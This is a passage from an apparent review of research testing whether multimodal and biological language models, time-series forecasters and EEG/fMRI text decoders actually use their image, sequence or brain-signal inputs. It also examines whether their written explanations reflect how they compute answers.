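PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The question text made the correct answer less likely on average on VQA-RAD, so text clues don't explain mirages there well. But a poor text clue isn't evidence of a false internal image. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained separate probes on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't, and accuracy stayed around 60%. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by intervening on the model's activity.

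### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to discourage mirages. A model trained to predict the correct answer gains from using the image only if the image says something that the question doesn't. In the ideal case, ignoring the image raises the loss by

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is the average uncertainty about the answer. If a question has the answer "yes" in 90% of cases and the image always settles it, ignoring the image costs about 0.33. For an evenly balanced question it costs 0.69, and for a question that the text fully answers it costs nothing. Training data also rarely include missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model what to do with them.

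Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the projector to match each question with its correct image. The second, called *support completion*, pairs each of 3,000 training questions separately with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer when it is given the correct image and to decline otherwise. This stage trains small additions to the language model and leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

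Ahmed and colleagues applied this to ten open models in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. Mirage rates on unsuitable images fell from 0.450–0.882 to 0.029–0.181. Their judge, GPT-5.5, tended to count more mirages than human annotators did, but the annotators also found a large drop. In a sample of responses, they found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate was 0.394 before training and 0.118 after.

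The improvement depends strongly on the type of image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the rates were:

| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong images of another kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong images of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusals on correct images | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False refusals varied between runs, from 3.5% to 25% for this model. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of correct images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

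The choice of training images mattered more than practice at refusing. In experiments with the second stage alone, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on correct images raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, consistent with the argument about ordinary training. Adding refusals to unanswerable questions about correct images gave a rate of 77.3%, while the full mix of correct, black and wrong images reduced it to 6.1%. Neither the encoder nor the projector changed in that experiment, so the language model must already have been receiving enough information to recognise most unsuitable images.

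A simpler safeguard works almost as well for this model. Ahmed and colleagues used the image–text model SigLIP to block images that didn't match the question. This filter gave the same mirage rate as the two-stage training (6.0%), with slightly fewer false refusals. However, when given correct images, the model answered 45.4% of questions correctly after the training and 38.4% with the filter, compared with 55.2% with neither.

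Learning to decline didn't noticeably improve the models' ability to read images. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on visual details, the trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%. Its refusals depend on the image, since it declined more often the more Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images. But it still accepted about a quarter of wrong images of the same kind as the correct one, so it could describe one patient's X-ray in answer to a question about another's.

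## Do biological reasoning models use the sequences they explain?

Biological reasoning models are language models trained further to answer questions about DNA, proteins or cells, often with written reasoning. Many receive the biological signal together with text about it, such as a gene's name or a list of a protein's known parts. A correct answer can therefore come from either input, just as a vision-language model can answer some questions about an X-ray from the patient's history. Fang and colleagues examined six such models using perturbation tests, evidence conflicts, linear probes and checks of the written reasoning, but did not apply all four methods to every model.

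### What each model receives

BioReason receives two stretches of DNA, one normal and one with a mutation, as embeddings from Evo 2. It also receives text naming the chromosome, a molecular pathway, the genes in that pathway and the mutated gene. It then has to identify the disease the mutation contributes to. In one example the gene is FUS and the answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A language model may well be able to give that answer from the gene's name alone.

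BioReason-Pro predicts a protein's functions as terms from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary. It receives the organism, the protein's InterPro annotations, embeddings from the protein network ESM3, and the GO terms that another network, GO-GPT, predicted for the protein, so its prompt already contains a draft of the answer.

The other four models get less help from text. ChatNT answers yes/no questions about a piece of DNA, and the questions contain no information about that piece. Prot2Text-V2 can receive a protein's name and species along with its sequence. Cell2Sentence-Scale, like the earlier Cell2Sentence, receives the names of a cell's 1,000 most active genes in order of activity. CellWhisperer receives an embedding of a cell's gene activity and can also take a gene list as text.

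BioReason's developers had not released its weights, so Fang and colleagues used versions that Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, had trained for *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. The original BioReason might behave somewhat differently.

### Shuffled sequences and conflicting evidence

In the perturbation tests, the researchers shuffled the sequence or the gene data. In the conflict tests, they paired the signal from one case with the text from another, using only cases that the model got right when the inputs matched.

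| Model and task | Change to the signal | Score before | Score after | Source followed in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason, disease | DNA shuffled | 0.847 | 0.847 | Gene and pathway text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro, protein function | Amino acids shuffled | 0.855 | 0.856 | GO-GPT's predictions, 99.7% |
| Prot2Text-V2, protein description | Amino acids shuffled, no name or species | – | 0.177 lower | Sequence, 97.0% |
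| ChatNT, splice donor sites | DNA shuffled | 0.988 | 0.502 | No conflict test |
| ChatNT, splice acceptor sites | DNA shuffled | 0.987 | 0.502 | No conflict test |
| ChatNT, TATA promoters | DNA shuffled | 0.971 | 0.577 | No conflict test |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale, cell type | Gene order shuffled | 0.446 | 0.351 | Gene list, 93.7% |
| CellWhisperer, lung cell type | Counts shuffled among genes | 0.84 | 0.25 | Embedding, 96.1% |

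The scores can't be compared between models because they measure different things. BioReason, ChatNT and Cell2Sentence-Scale are scored on accuracy. BioReason-Pro's score is a version of F1 that gives more weight to more specific GO terms, and Prot2Text-V2's score is the similarity of its output to the curators' text. CellWhisperer's score is the share of cells of other types whose embeddings make the tested cell's correct label less likely than the tested cell's own embedding does.

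A good detector would be expected to fall to about 50% on splice sites (the places where a cell cuts and rejoins RNA), as ChatNT did. Shuffling destroys most splice sites, so a good detector should answer "no" almost every time. But the researchers scored the shuffled sequences against the original answers, half of which were "yes", so about half of those "no" answers would be marked wrong.

The percentages for conflicts can't be used to rank the models either, because the competing text was much stronger for some models than for others. BioReason-Pro was given a draft of the answer, while Prot2Text-V2 was given only a protein's name. The draft consists of GO-GPT's predictions, which are also computed from the protein's sequence, and Fang and colleagues left those predictions intact when they shuffled the sequence for ESM3. In ordinary use, BioReason-Pro's answers therefore depend on the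 protein, but mostly through GO-GPT. The direct input from ESM3 adds almost nothing to the score.

Lu and colleagues found a similar result with different data while testing RumiFold. On about 3,700 test proteins, GO-GPT's predictions alone scored 0.662, while BioReason-Pro, which received those predictions and wrote out its reasoning, scored 0.655.

### Why answers can change while accuracy does not

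BioReason does respond to its DNA input. Shuffling the DNA changed 101 of its 1,449 answers, and running the same prompt twice changed none. Of those 101 answers, 36 went from wrong to right, 35 from right to wrong and 30 from one wrong disease to another. The change in accuracy was therefore

(36 − 35) / 1,449 ≈ +0.0007

BioReason-Pro is even more sensitive to shuffling, which changed its set of GO terms for 46.8% of 14,102 human proteins. But the new set was better for 11.2% of proteins and worse for 10.8%. Measuring only whether the output changed would have suggested that the sequence matters a great deal.

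One likely explanation is that the text sometimes leaves two answers almost equally probable. Any change in the embeddings can then change the model's answer, from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. In such cases the real embedding affects the answer but makes it no more accurate than a scrambled one would.

The benchmark also gives BioReason little opportunity to benefit from DNA. Its 1,449 questions use only 186 different texts, and most of those texts appear with only one disease. The rest account for only 165 questions. A lookup table from gene name to disease, built from the training questions, answered 93.2% of the test questions correctly.

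For the other 1,284 questions, the text supplies the answer, so accuracy could stay the same even if the model were able to use the DNA. The cases where the DNA and the text pointed to different diseases partly resolve this ambiguity, because BioReason nearly always named the disease that matched the text.

### What the probes add

Fang and colleagues used the 165 ambiguous questions to test whether the DNA embeddings contain anything useful. A linear probe on Evo 2's output predicted the correct disease for 73.6% of them, and a probe on the embeddings after BioReason's projector for 73.5%. The projector therefore keeps the information that the probe uses. For comparison, choosing the disease that most often accompanied the same text was correct 70.8% of the time.

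The probe beat the text lookup by less than five questions, and its lead comes mainly from one gene, PRNP, which accounts for 98 of the 165 questions. Adding the text to the embeddings lowered the score. So there is only weak evidence that the DNA adds much information about the disease beyond what is in the text. There is better evidence that BioReason handles these questions badly wherever the information comes from, since the fine-tuned versions that Fang and colleagues compared scored only about 42–58% on them, well below the text lookup.

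The BioReason-Pro test used 540 proteins from 140 InterPro families whose members differ in some function, so the family annotation alone can't show which members have that function. The table gives the average AUROC within families, where 0.5 is chance.

| Property | Probe on ESM3 | Probe after the projector | BioReason-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.729 |
| Targeting to an organelle | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
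| DNA binding | 0.830 | 0.898 | 0.736 |

The gap is clear only for DNA binding, where a simple classifier (a probe) trained on the embeddings predicts much better than BioReason-Pro does with all its inputs, on a test of 109 proteins. For enzyme activity, the probe trained on the projector's output does slightly worse than BioReason-Pro. The probes also had an advantage, because each was trained on a single property. Some of the "no" labels may be wrong, since they come from missing annotations.

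### What the written reasoning gets wrong

BioReason's reasoning starts with the mutation, for example a change from T to C, and then moves from the gene to the disease. Fang and colleagues checked whether the stated mutation was correct on 111 held-out questions about single-letter substitutions. The final version of the model gave the right pair of letters in 7.2% of cases, and an earlier version did in 3.6%. With 12 possible substitutions, random guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

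The final version had stopped responding to the DNA at this step. In all 145 held-out answers, it wrote that T had changed to C, and it did the same when the researchers shuffled the DNA. The reasoning also gives the mutation's exact position on the chromosome, which isn't in the prompt. These details make the text look like an analysis of a particular mutation, but the model could have written them for any question.

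BioReason-Pro's reasoning sometimes doesn't match its final answer. In 53 cases, the InterPro annotations came from a different protein and implied a function missing from the original protein's own annotations. The reasoning cited the misleading annotation every time, and in 23 cases it also described the implied function in its own words. None of the 53 final answers included that function. For example, one reasoning text mentions a module that recognises DNA, but the final list of functions has no DNA-binding term.

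Ignoring the InterPro annotations was reasonable there, because both GO-GPT and ESM3 pointed to the other protein. But someone who reads the reasoning would expect the opposite answer.

Cell2Sentence-Scale is the clearest example of a model that uses its input to answer but mostly doesn't explain how. Its answers depend heavily on marker genes, which are noticeably more active in one type of cell than in others. When Fang and colleagues deleted a cell's marker genes from the model's input list, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 12.7%. Deleting the same number of similarly active genes that weren't markers left it at 44.6%.

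The researchers then asked the model to name the genes that supported its answer. It listed 63–68 genes per cell on average, and 63–85% of them were genes for ribosomal proteins, which are part of the machinery every cell uses to make proteins. Only 10.6% of the listed genes were markers of the cell's annotated type, fewer than the 16.2% expected from a random draw from the cell's gene list. The first five genes it listed were somewhat better, at 21.6% markers compared with 16.1% for random genes.

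Those first genes also tended to support whatever answer the model gave. When the model named a wrong cell type from the same dataset, 24.2% of the first five genes were markers of that type, compared with 9.9% for a random draw. The explanation may be faithful, if those genes led the model to the wrong answer, or the model may have picked them to fit an answer it had already written. Fang and colleagues' data can't show which happened, because the prompt asked for the cell type first.

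Asking the model for better reasons barely helped. When a prompt asked for at most ten genes and no ribosomal ones, the model still listed about 62 genes, 70% of them ribosomal. Asking for a rationale also changed the predicted cell type for 18.2% of cells, and overall accuracy fell from 45% to 41%. The model may therefore be explaining a different answer from the one it would have given if it hadn't been asked for a rationale.

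### Why more training did not help

Developers usually train such models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers with their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The second stage raised BioReason's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.7%, but shuffling the DNA made almost no difference before or after this stage. Reinforcement learning also raised BioReason-Pro's score from 0.829 to 0.855. Across 42 versions of BioReason with different sizes and amounts of training, the more accurate ones did not consistently benefit more from real DNA.

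Better results on unfamiliar questions are not good evidence that a model uses DNA more. Fesser and colleagues tested BioReason models on molecular pathways absent from their training data. With more supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model's accuracy on familiar pathways kept rising, from about 68% to 90%, while its accuracy on new pathways peaked at about 73% and then fell. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new pathways by about 5 points.

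But a new pathway seldom involves a new gene. Fang and colleagues examined 145 questions about pathways held out of training, and 139 concerned a gene that also appeared in training. A simple lookup from gene name to disease answered 91.7% of the questions correctly. A model can therefore improve on this test by better recalling which disease goes with which gene.

Training does little to teach a model to use a signal that adds no information to the text, as Ahmed and colleagues argued about images. BioReason's training prompts always included the gene's name, and BioReason-Pro's always included GO-GPT's predictions. But Prot2Text-V2's training replaced the protein's name and the species with "unknown", each independently 80% of the time. ChatNT, CellWhisperer and Cell2Sentence-Scale were given no text during training that revealed the answer without the signal.

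The six models thus divide neatly by their training prompts. Fang and colleagues call this only an observation, because the models also differ in design, task, data and size. One could test whether the prompts explain the split by training two copies of BioReason, one with the gene and pathway text hidden in most prompts.

A more direct remedy was to train BioReason to name the changed letters before the disease. With short stretches of DNA, the model then named the right pair in 67.1% of held-out cases, compared with 12.2% when the DNA was shuffled. It had apparently started to use the embeddings. But shuffling lowered its accuracy on the disease by only 2.1 points, so naming the letters had little connection with naming the disease.

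Most of that skill was also memorization. The same DNA had appeared in training for 135 of the 145 held-out questions. On DNA it hadn't seen, the model named the right letters only 14.8% of the time, and always answering that T had changed to C would have been right 11.1% of the time.

Larger models don't always have this problem. When Cell2Sentence-Scale grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 44.6%. Deleting all the marker genes lowered the small model's accuracy by 22 points more than deleting comparable genes did, and the large model's by 32 points more. This model receives only the gene list as a description of the cell, so relying on it more is the obvious way to improve.

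### Answers remembered from similar proteins

A very simple program that finds the most similar training protein and copies its description would follow the sequence in every evidence conflict, and shuffling the sequence would ruin its answers. Prot2Text-V2's 97.0% shows that its descriptions depend on the sequence, but the model could be using the sequence in much the same way as this program.

*Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such retrieval with trained protein language models. According to Lu and colleagues, it found that retrieval matched or beat the trained models on text-based benchmarks. Lu and colleagues found the same on Mol-Instructions, a collection of questions about proteins, where most test proteins have a nearly identical relative in the training set. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest series of words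 that an answer shares, in order, with the reference. The last two columns cover only test proteins whose sequences are less than 50% or 30% identical to any in the training set.

| Method | All proteins | Below 50% identity | Below 30% identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest protein's answer | 67.3 | 56.7 | 42.5 |
| RumiFold | 66.2 | 56.4 | 45.9 |
| Same language model and encoder, without learning to fold | 63.1 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
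| Template, no trained model | 40.7 | 40.4 | 38.8 |

RumiFold beats copying only on the least familiar proteins. On those, it scores only 7 points higher than a template, because the reference answers share so much standard wording. The best of seven earlier systems scored 53.0 on a sample of the questions, and five scored below 40.

The advantage over copying also depends on which embeddings the lookup uses. On the curators' descriptions in the Prot2Text benchmark, RumiFold scored 41.0 on BLEU-4, while a lookup that used RumiFold's input embeddings to find the nearest protein and copy its description scored 33.5. Lu and colleagues note that RumiFold was the only model to beat its own lookup. However, a version they trained on an earlier layer of the same encoder scored 42.5, while a lookup in that layer scored 45.9. The original version beat its lookup partly because it used a layer in which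 proteins with similar functions were harder to find.

Scores on GO terms are also lower for unfamiliar proteins. RumiFold scored 0.683 over all test proteins and the newer version of GO-GPT 0.666, but they scored 0.508 and 0.511 on proteins with less than 50% identity to the training set. GO-GPT's gains late in training came mainly on proteins with very close relatives in the training set, which Lu and colleagues interpret as growing recall of the training data.

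In practice, retrieval may be a good way to describe a protein. In *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer from the database entries of similar proteins found with BLAST. They report that this system scores 40 points higher than fine-tuned models on proteins unlike the training data. The comparison somewhat favours their system because it can search all of UniProt, but users can inspect the entries behind its answers.

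### Adding a sequence to its annotations

In *Lost in Tokenization*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models need a protein's sequence when they already have text describing the protein. They used standard tools to find each protein's known domains and the GO terms of a close relative. They then gave six models the sequence, this information as text, or both, and asked about the protein's function, pathway and location in the cell. Another language model graded the answers out of 100.

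| Model | Sequence only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 43.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Evolla | 59.9 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| NatureLM | 6.8 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 75.8 | 76.5 |

Text alone was far better than the sequence alone for every model. Adding the sequence to the text lowered the overall score for four models and raised it slightly for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5. The change was about one point or less for every model except Evolla and Intern-S1, which lost more than two points. The table doesn't fully support Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that adding the sequence "consistently degrades performance" and that raw sequences act as noise.

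For most of these models, it is more accurate to call the sequence redundant, because the tools had already derived the text from it, often including a relative's functions. Evolla clearly gets some information from the sequence, since it scores 59.9 with the sequence alone. Its score drops by 3.5 points when it receives both inputs, which suggests that it combines them badly.

The sequence-only scores for general chatbots also need caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6 on location in the cell but 10.4 on function. There are fairly few common locations, so a model may score well by guessing a likely one. Comparing Gemini's answers for real and shuffled sequences would show how much of the 77.6 depends on the sequence.

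### An answer that depends on the active site

Lu and colleagues built RumiFold by training a general language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from embeddings of its amino acids. The model processes the whole protein twice to predict the shape, and then answers questions. During the second pass, every layer stores two sets of numbers for each amino acid, called the key and the value. The key determines how much attention the amino acid gets later, and the value holds the content that gets passed on. RumiFold is given no text about the protein when it predicts function, and its answer can draw on the protein only through these keys and values.

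This design let Lu and colleagues add a second step to their mutation experiment. In the first step, replacing the catalytic residues removed the answer "catalytic" for 32% of enzymes. In the second, they kept the mutant sequence but restored the original record at the catalytic residues alone. The table covers the 1,037 enzymes that they tested under every condition.

| Condition | Still "catalytic", all enzymes | Still "catalytic", the 339 whose answer the mutation changed |
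|---|---|---|
| Catalytic residues replaced | 67% | 0% |
| Same number of random residues replaced | 97% | 93% |
| Catalytic residues replaced, their original record restored | 96% | 90% |
| Catalytic residues replaced, record restored elsewhere | 67% | 3% |

Restoring the record at those few positions brought back 90% of the lost answers. Restoring only the values brought back 64%, and restoring only the keys brought back 26%. The researchers also blocked the 256 attention heads (the parts of the network that fetch information from other positions) that attended most to the catalytic residues. Only 11% of the 339 answers then remained "catalytic", compared with 80% after blocking 256 random heads.

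In a mutation experiment alone, the model's answer might change simply because the altered protein is an unusual input. The restoration makes that explanation much less likely, because the rest of the record still comes from the mutant. For these 339 enzymes, there is therefore good evidence that the model answered as it did because of the active site.

The model also seems to use the protein's shape. Lu and colleagues blanked out residues that are near the active site in space but far from it along the chain, and the written answer changed for 16% of proteins. When they blanked out similar residues that are far from the site in space, the answer changed for only 3%.

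This account doesn't extend to every enzyme or every mutation. The model still answered "catalytic" for two thirds of enzymes after they lost their catalytic residues. This is understandable because the rest of the protein still resembles an enzyme, but it means the active site was not essential to those answers. The model is also poor at predicting the effect of a single mutation. Mutations known to abolish or reduce an enzyme's activity changed the model's answer in 12% of cases, compared with 7% for mutations known to be harmless.

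Lu and colleagues could also change the answer by editing the record directly. For each of five functions, they calculated the average difference between the records of proteins with and without it, then added that difference to the records of proteins that lacked it. The model then named the added function for 76% of proteins when it was RNA binding, but only 9% when it was ATP binding. The edits were crude, because the model still named only 14–57% of the functions it had named before, compared with 84–89% after a random edit of the same size.

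### An explanation that does not say how

All the evidence so far for "because of the active site" comes from experiments on RumiFold rather than from what it writes. The model can also write its own explanation. In one training stage, it learned to list the functional residues it finds, then explain what they imply, and finally state the protein's function.

These texts are often wrong, and one part can be right when another is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested an earlier version of the model on 113 held-out proteins. It got both the residues and the function right for 57, both wrong for 18, and only one of the two right for 38. For one protein, the text correctly identified aspartate 174 as the active site but called the protein a serine protease, which relies on a different amino acid, instead of an aspartic protease.

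Even when everything in such a text is correct, the model may not have used the listed residues to predict the function. Lu and colleagues tested this by varying the list of residues in the prompt before the model predicted GO terms.

| Evidence in the prompt | Score on GO terms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.683 |
| The model's own list of functional residues | 0.624 |
| The same list with random positions | 0.623 |
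| A list written for another protein | 0.625 |

The list of residues made the predictions worse, and a list from the wrong protein did no more harm than the model's own. This is strong evidence that RumiFold doesn't predict these functions from the residues it lists.

The lists don't come directly from the positions they name either. After the model wrote a statement such as "binds zinc at Cys 14", the researchers erased the record at the named residue, but the model still made the statement 93% of the time. However, each residue's record also contains information about the rest of the chain, so other records may still contain the information that position 14 holds a cysteine. Replacing that cysteine in the original sequence and processing the protein again would test whether the statement depends on the residue at all.

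Lu and colleagues conclude that the written format is useful for seeing what the model associates with a protein, and is not evidence of how it computes an answer. This is close to Sarkar's view of language models' explanations in general, but here experiments support it. RumiFold's answers depend on the protein, and for many enzymes they depend on the residues that carry out the chemistry. A biologist who asks the model for its reasons could still be misled, because the text may name the right residues even when the model didn't use them.

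A model's output can depend heavily on a protein without explaining anything about it. In an informal experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a version of RumiFold various proteins and asked what it had been trained on. When given ACE2, an enzyme that cuts other proteins, the model listed proteins and peptides as its training material, as if the question were about the enzyme. When given insulin, it replied that it had been trained as a nurse.

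## Do text accounts of time series and brain recordings follow the data?

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as daily share prices or traffic speeds. Language models often receive time series together with text, as they do protein sequences, so a correct prediction can come from either input. Brain recordings are also time series, but decoders usually receive them without text, so the main alternative source of a correct output is the language prior, the decoder's expectations about which words are likely.

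### Reasons for a forecast

In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) had a language model explain forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 share index and freight prices, using evidence their system retrieved. The explanations came close to analysts' explanations in readability, consistency and persuasiveness. But the language model was given each forecast after it had been made, so its explanations are arguments for the forecast, not accounts of how the forecasting method produced it.

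*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models that make the prediction themselves and then explain it. The benchmark has 4,856 records, 3,000 about finance and 1,856 about traffic. A model receives a history of measurements and a report of an event, such as an analyst's downgrade or a road accident. It then chooses the expected response from a few options: a strong or weak rise or fall in the share price, or one of three levels for traffic.

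The main test uses 546 pairs of records. In 436 pairs only the history differs, and in 110 only the event. Rules based on research into markets and traffic determine the right answers, which always differ within a pair. For example, unexpectedly good earnings should raise a stable share price strongly, but raise it less if the price has already climbed. The model receives the two records separately and doesn't know that they belong together. Gong and colleagues then calculate

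citation rate = pairs whose explanations mention the changed factor / all pairs

behavioural support = pairs that mention it and have both answers right / pairs that mention it

In one pair, a share had fallen about 10% over 30 days. One version reported an analyst's downgrade and the other an upgrade. The model MiniMax-M3 correctly called the downgrade negative and the upgrade positive, but predicted a strong fall both times.

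The table shows five of the ten models on pairs in which the history changed.

| Model | Traffic: factor cited | Traffic: support | Finance: factor cited | Finance: support | Finance: both right, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 21.6% | 11.0% | 30.3% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.3% | 9.2% | 38.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 11.0% | 39.3% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
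| GLM-5 | 100.0% | 4.4% | 53.3% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 14.6% | 9.3% |

In traffic, eight of the ten models cited the changed factor in over 90% of pairs, but support never reached 22%. The predictions may still have responded to the factor, because support requires both answers to be right, and a prediction that moved to the wrong level counts as unsupported. Random guessing among three levels would get both answers right in 1/9 of pairs (11%), and several models did no better. The traffic figures therefore mainly show that the models were bad at the task.

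The finance results are better evidence that predictions failed to follow the history. The two records in a pair have different right answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both can never get the pair right. All ten models got 6 to 16 percentage points fewer pairs right than their accuracy on single records would imply if the two answers were independent. In traffic the difference was small, with some models above the expected rate and others below it.

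In finance, all ten models did better on pairs where they cited the changed factor than on pairs overall, so a citation was some evidence that the model had answered correctly. The figures for DeepSeek R1 imply that it got both answers right in 30% of the pairs where it cited the factor and in about 12% of the others. When a model mentions the factor every time, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in traffic, its citations can't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

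The task is hard but possible. Three people answered a sample of the same questions and got both answers right in 53% of finance pairs and 47% of traffic pairs, compared with 20% and 30% for the best model on each. Gong and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on ordinary examples with answers and reasons. The models got better at selecting relevant evidence but didn't consistently get more pairs right. Counting how often the answer changed at all, with and without a citation, would distinguish predictions that don't depend on a factor from predictions that use it badly.

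### Language models as judges of explanations

Checking such explanations by hand is slow, so researchers would like language models to do it. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) generated 500 artificial time series and used rules to write three explanations of each: one correct, one with altered numbers and one wrong. They asked six models to write their own explanations, pick the best of the three, and label single explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

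| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the correct one | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations much more reliably than they write them. Some of that gap comes from the task, since guessing gets a third of the judgements right but almost never produces a correct explanation. LLaMA-3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku were about as good as guessing at judging explanations. The best model misjudged more than a quarter of them, on artificial data with errors introduced by rule. Several of these models are small or old, so newer ones may do better.

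Even a perfect judge of this kind would test only whether an explanation is correct about the data. MiniMax-M3's statement that an upgrade is good news would pass, although the prediction did not reflect it.

### Teacher forcing

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Many attempts to turn EEG into sentences use ZuCo, a collection of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. In a widely used design by Wang and Ji, an encoder converts the EEG for each word into embeddings, and the pretrained language model BART writes the sentence from them.

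A decoder of this kind writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. With *teacher forcing*, the decoder receives the true earlier words instead of its own:

with teacher forcing: P(next word | recording, true words so far)

in real use: P(next word | recording, words the decoder has written so far)

Suppose someone reads "The dog chased the cat up the tree", and the decoder's first guess is "He". In real use, it has to continue from "He", and the rest of the sentence will probably be wrong too. With teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces "He" with "The" before the next guess and corrects each later mistake in the same way. By the last word, the decoder has been given "The dog chased the cat up the" and can guess "tree" without using the brain recording. Teacher forcing is a normal way to train language models, but the correct words aren't available when decoding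 the speech of a patient who can't speak.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* that earlier evaluations had used teacher forcing, often without saying so. They retested Wang and Ji's design with three language models. They also trained and tested each version on random numbers instead of EEG, a control called a *noise baseline*. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which measure the share of single words that match the reference.

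| Language model | EEG, teacher forcing | Noise, teacher forcing | EEG, no teacher forcing | Noise, no teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 39.3 | 39.7 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | 38.2 | 39.2 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | 43.5 | 43.6 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Teacher forcing raised the scores at least two and a half times, but the recording made almost no difference with or without it. For one film review, the teacher-forced decoders wrote the same garbled sentence from EEG and from noise. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for that review.

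Jo and colleagues credit an earlier study of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with comparing a decoder against noise. They made the same comparison for the standard EEG models, which had not been tested this way. They found that these decoders learned little or nothing from ZuCo's EEG, but a different decoder or better recordings might still work.

### Repeating the same sentence

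Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the ZuCo dataset and couldn't statistically distinguish the models' results on real EEG from those on noise. They blame the dataset, because EEG changes from day to day with attention, fatigue and electrode position, and ZuCo doesn't have the same person read a sentence repeatedly across sessions. Without those repetitions, a model can't learn which part of the signal stays the same.

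For their own benchmark, COFETT, the researchers had two participants read sentences and silently recall them word by word over eight days. The participants repeated one set four times and another 16 times. The researchers trained each model to predict the sentence's embedding instead of its words, then measured the correlation between the predicted and true embeddings. This removes teacher forcing, because the model doesn't generate text.

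With repetitions, the correlations were 0.09–0.17 for EEG and 0.01–0.07 for noise. Replacing the repetitions with new sentences, while keeping the total recording time the same, shrank the gap between EEG and noise to less than 0.01 for every model.

This is weak support for the claim that EEG-to-text is feasible. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the variation, and when the models had to write text, they still scored about the same on real EEG as on noise. The analysis of how performance grows with data tested the models on later repetitions of sentences that were also available for training, and adding other sentences did not improve performance further. The models may therefore have learned to recognise particular sentences, which is much easier than decoding new ones. A direct comparison of recordings made by the same person within a short period also found almost the same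 similarity for different sentences (21.5%) as for the same sentence (21.7%).

Other researchers are more optimistic about existing data. *Brain-CLIPLM* describes a system that extracts keywords from ZuCo's EEG, then has a language model build a sentence around them. It reports that the EEG adds information about the particular sentence beyond the language prior. If so, the keywords are decoded from the EEG, and the rest of the sentence is the language model's guess.

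A larger study, *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025), decoded single words rather than whole sentences. It used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people who read or heard five million words in total. The model could decode some words that were absent from its training data, which sentence recognition can't explain. MEG was easier to decode than EEG, and performance kept improving with more data.

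### Stories and videos from brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow. It is slower than EEG but locates activity much more precisely. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues used fMRI to decode stories people were listening to. A language model proposes continuations of the text, a second model predicts the brain activity each would produce, and the decoder keeps those whose predicted activity best matches the scan. The decoder builds on its own earlier words, so it doesn't need teacher forcing.

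The decoder recovers the gist more often than the wording. In one passage the narrator tells someone to leave her alone, but in the decoded text another woman says this to the narrator. Matuschak's notes on the preprint give a word error rate of 0.92–0.94, so correcting the output would take almost as many changes as the story has words. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that the study had only three participants, each of whom listened to stories in the scanner for 16 hours.

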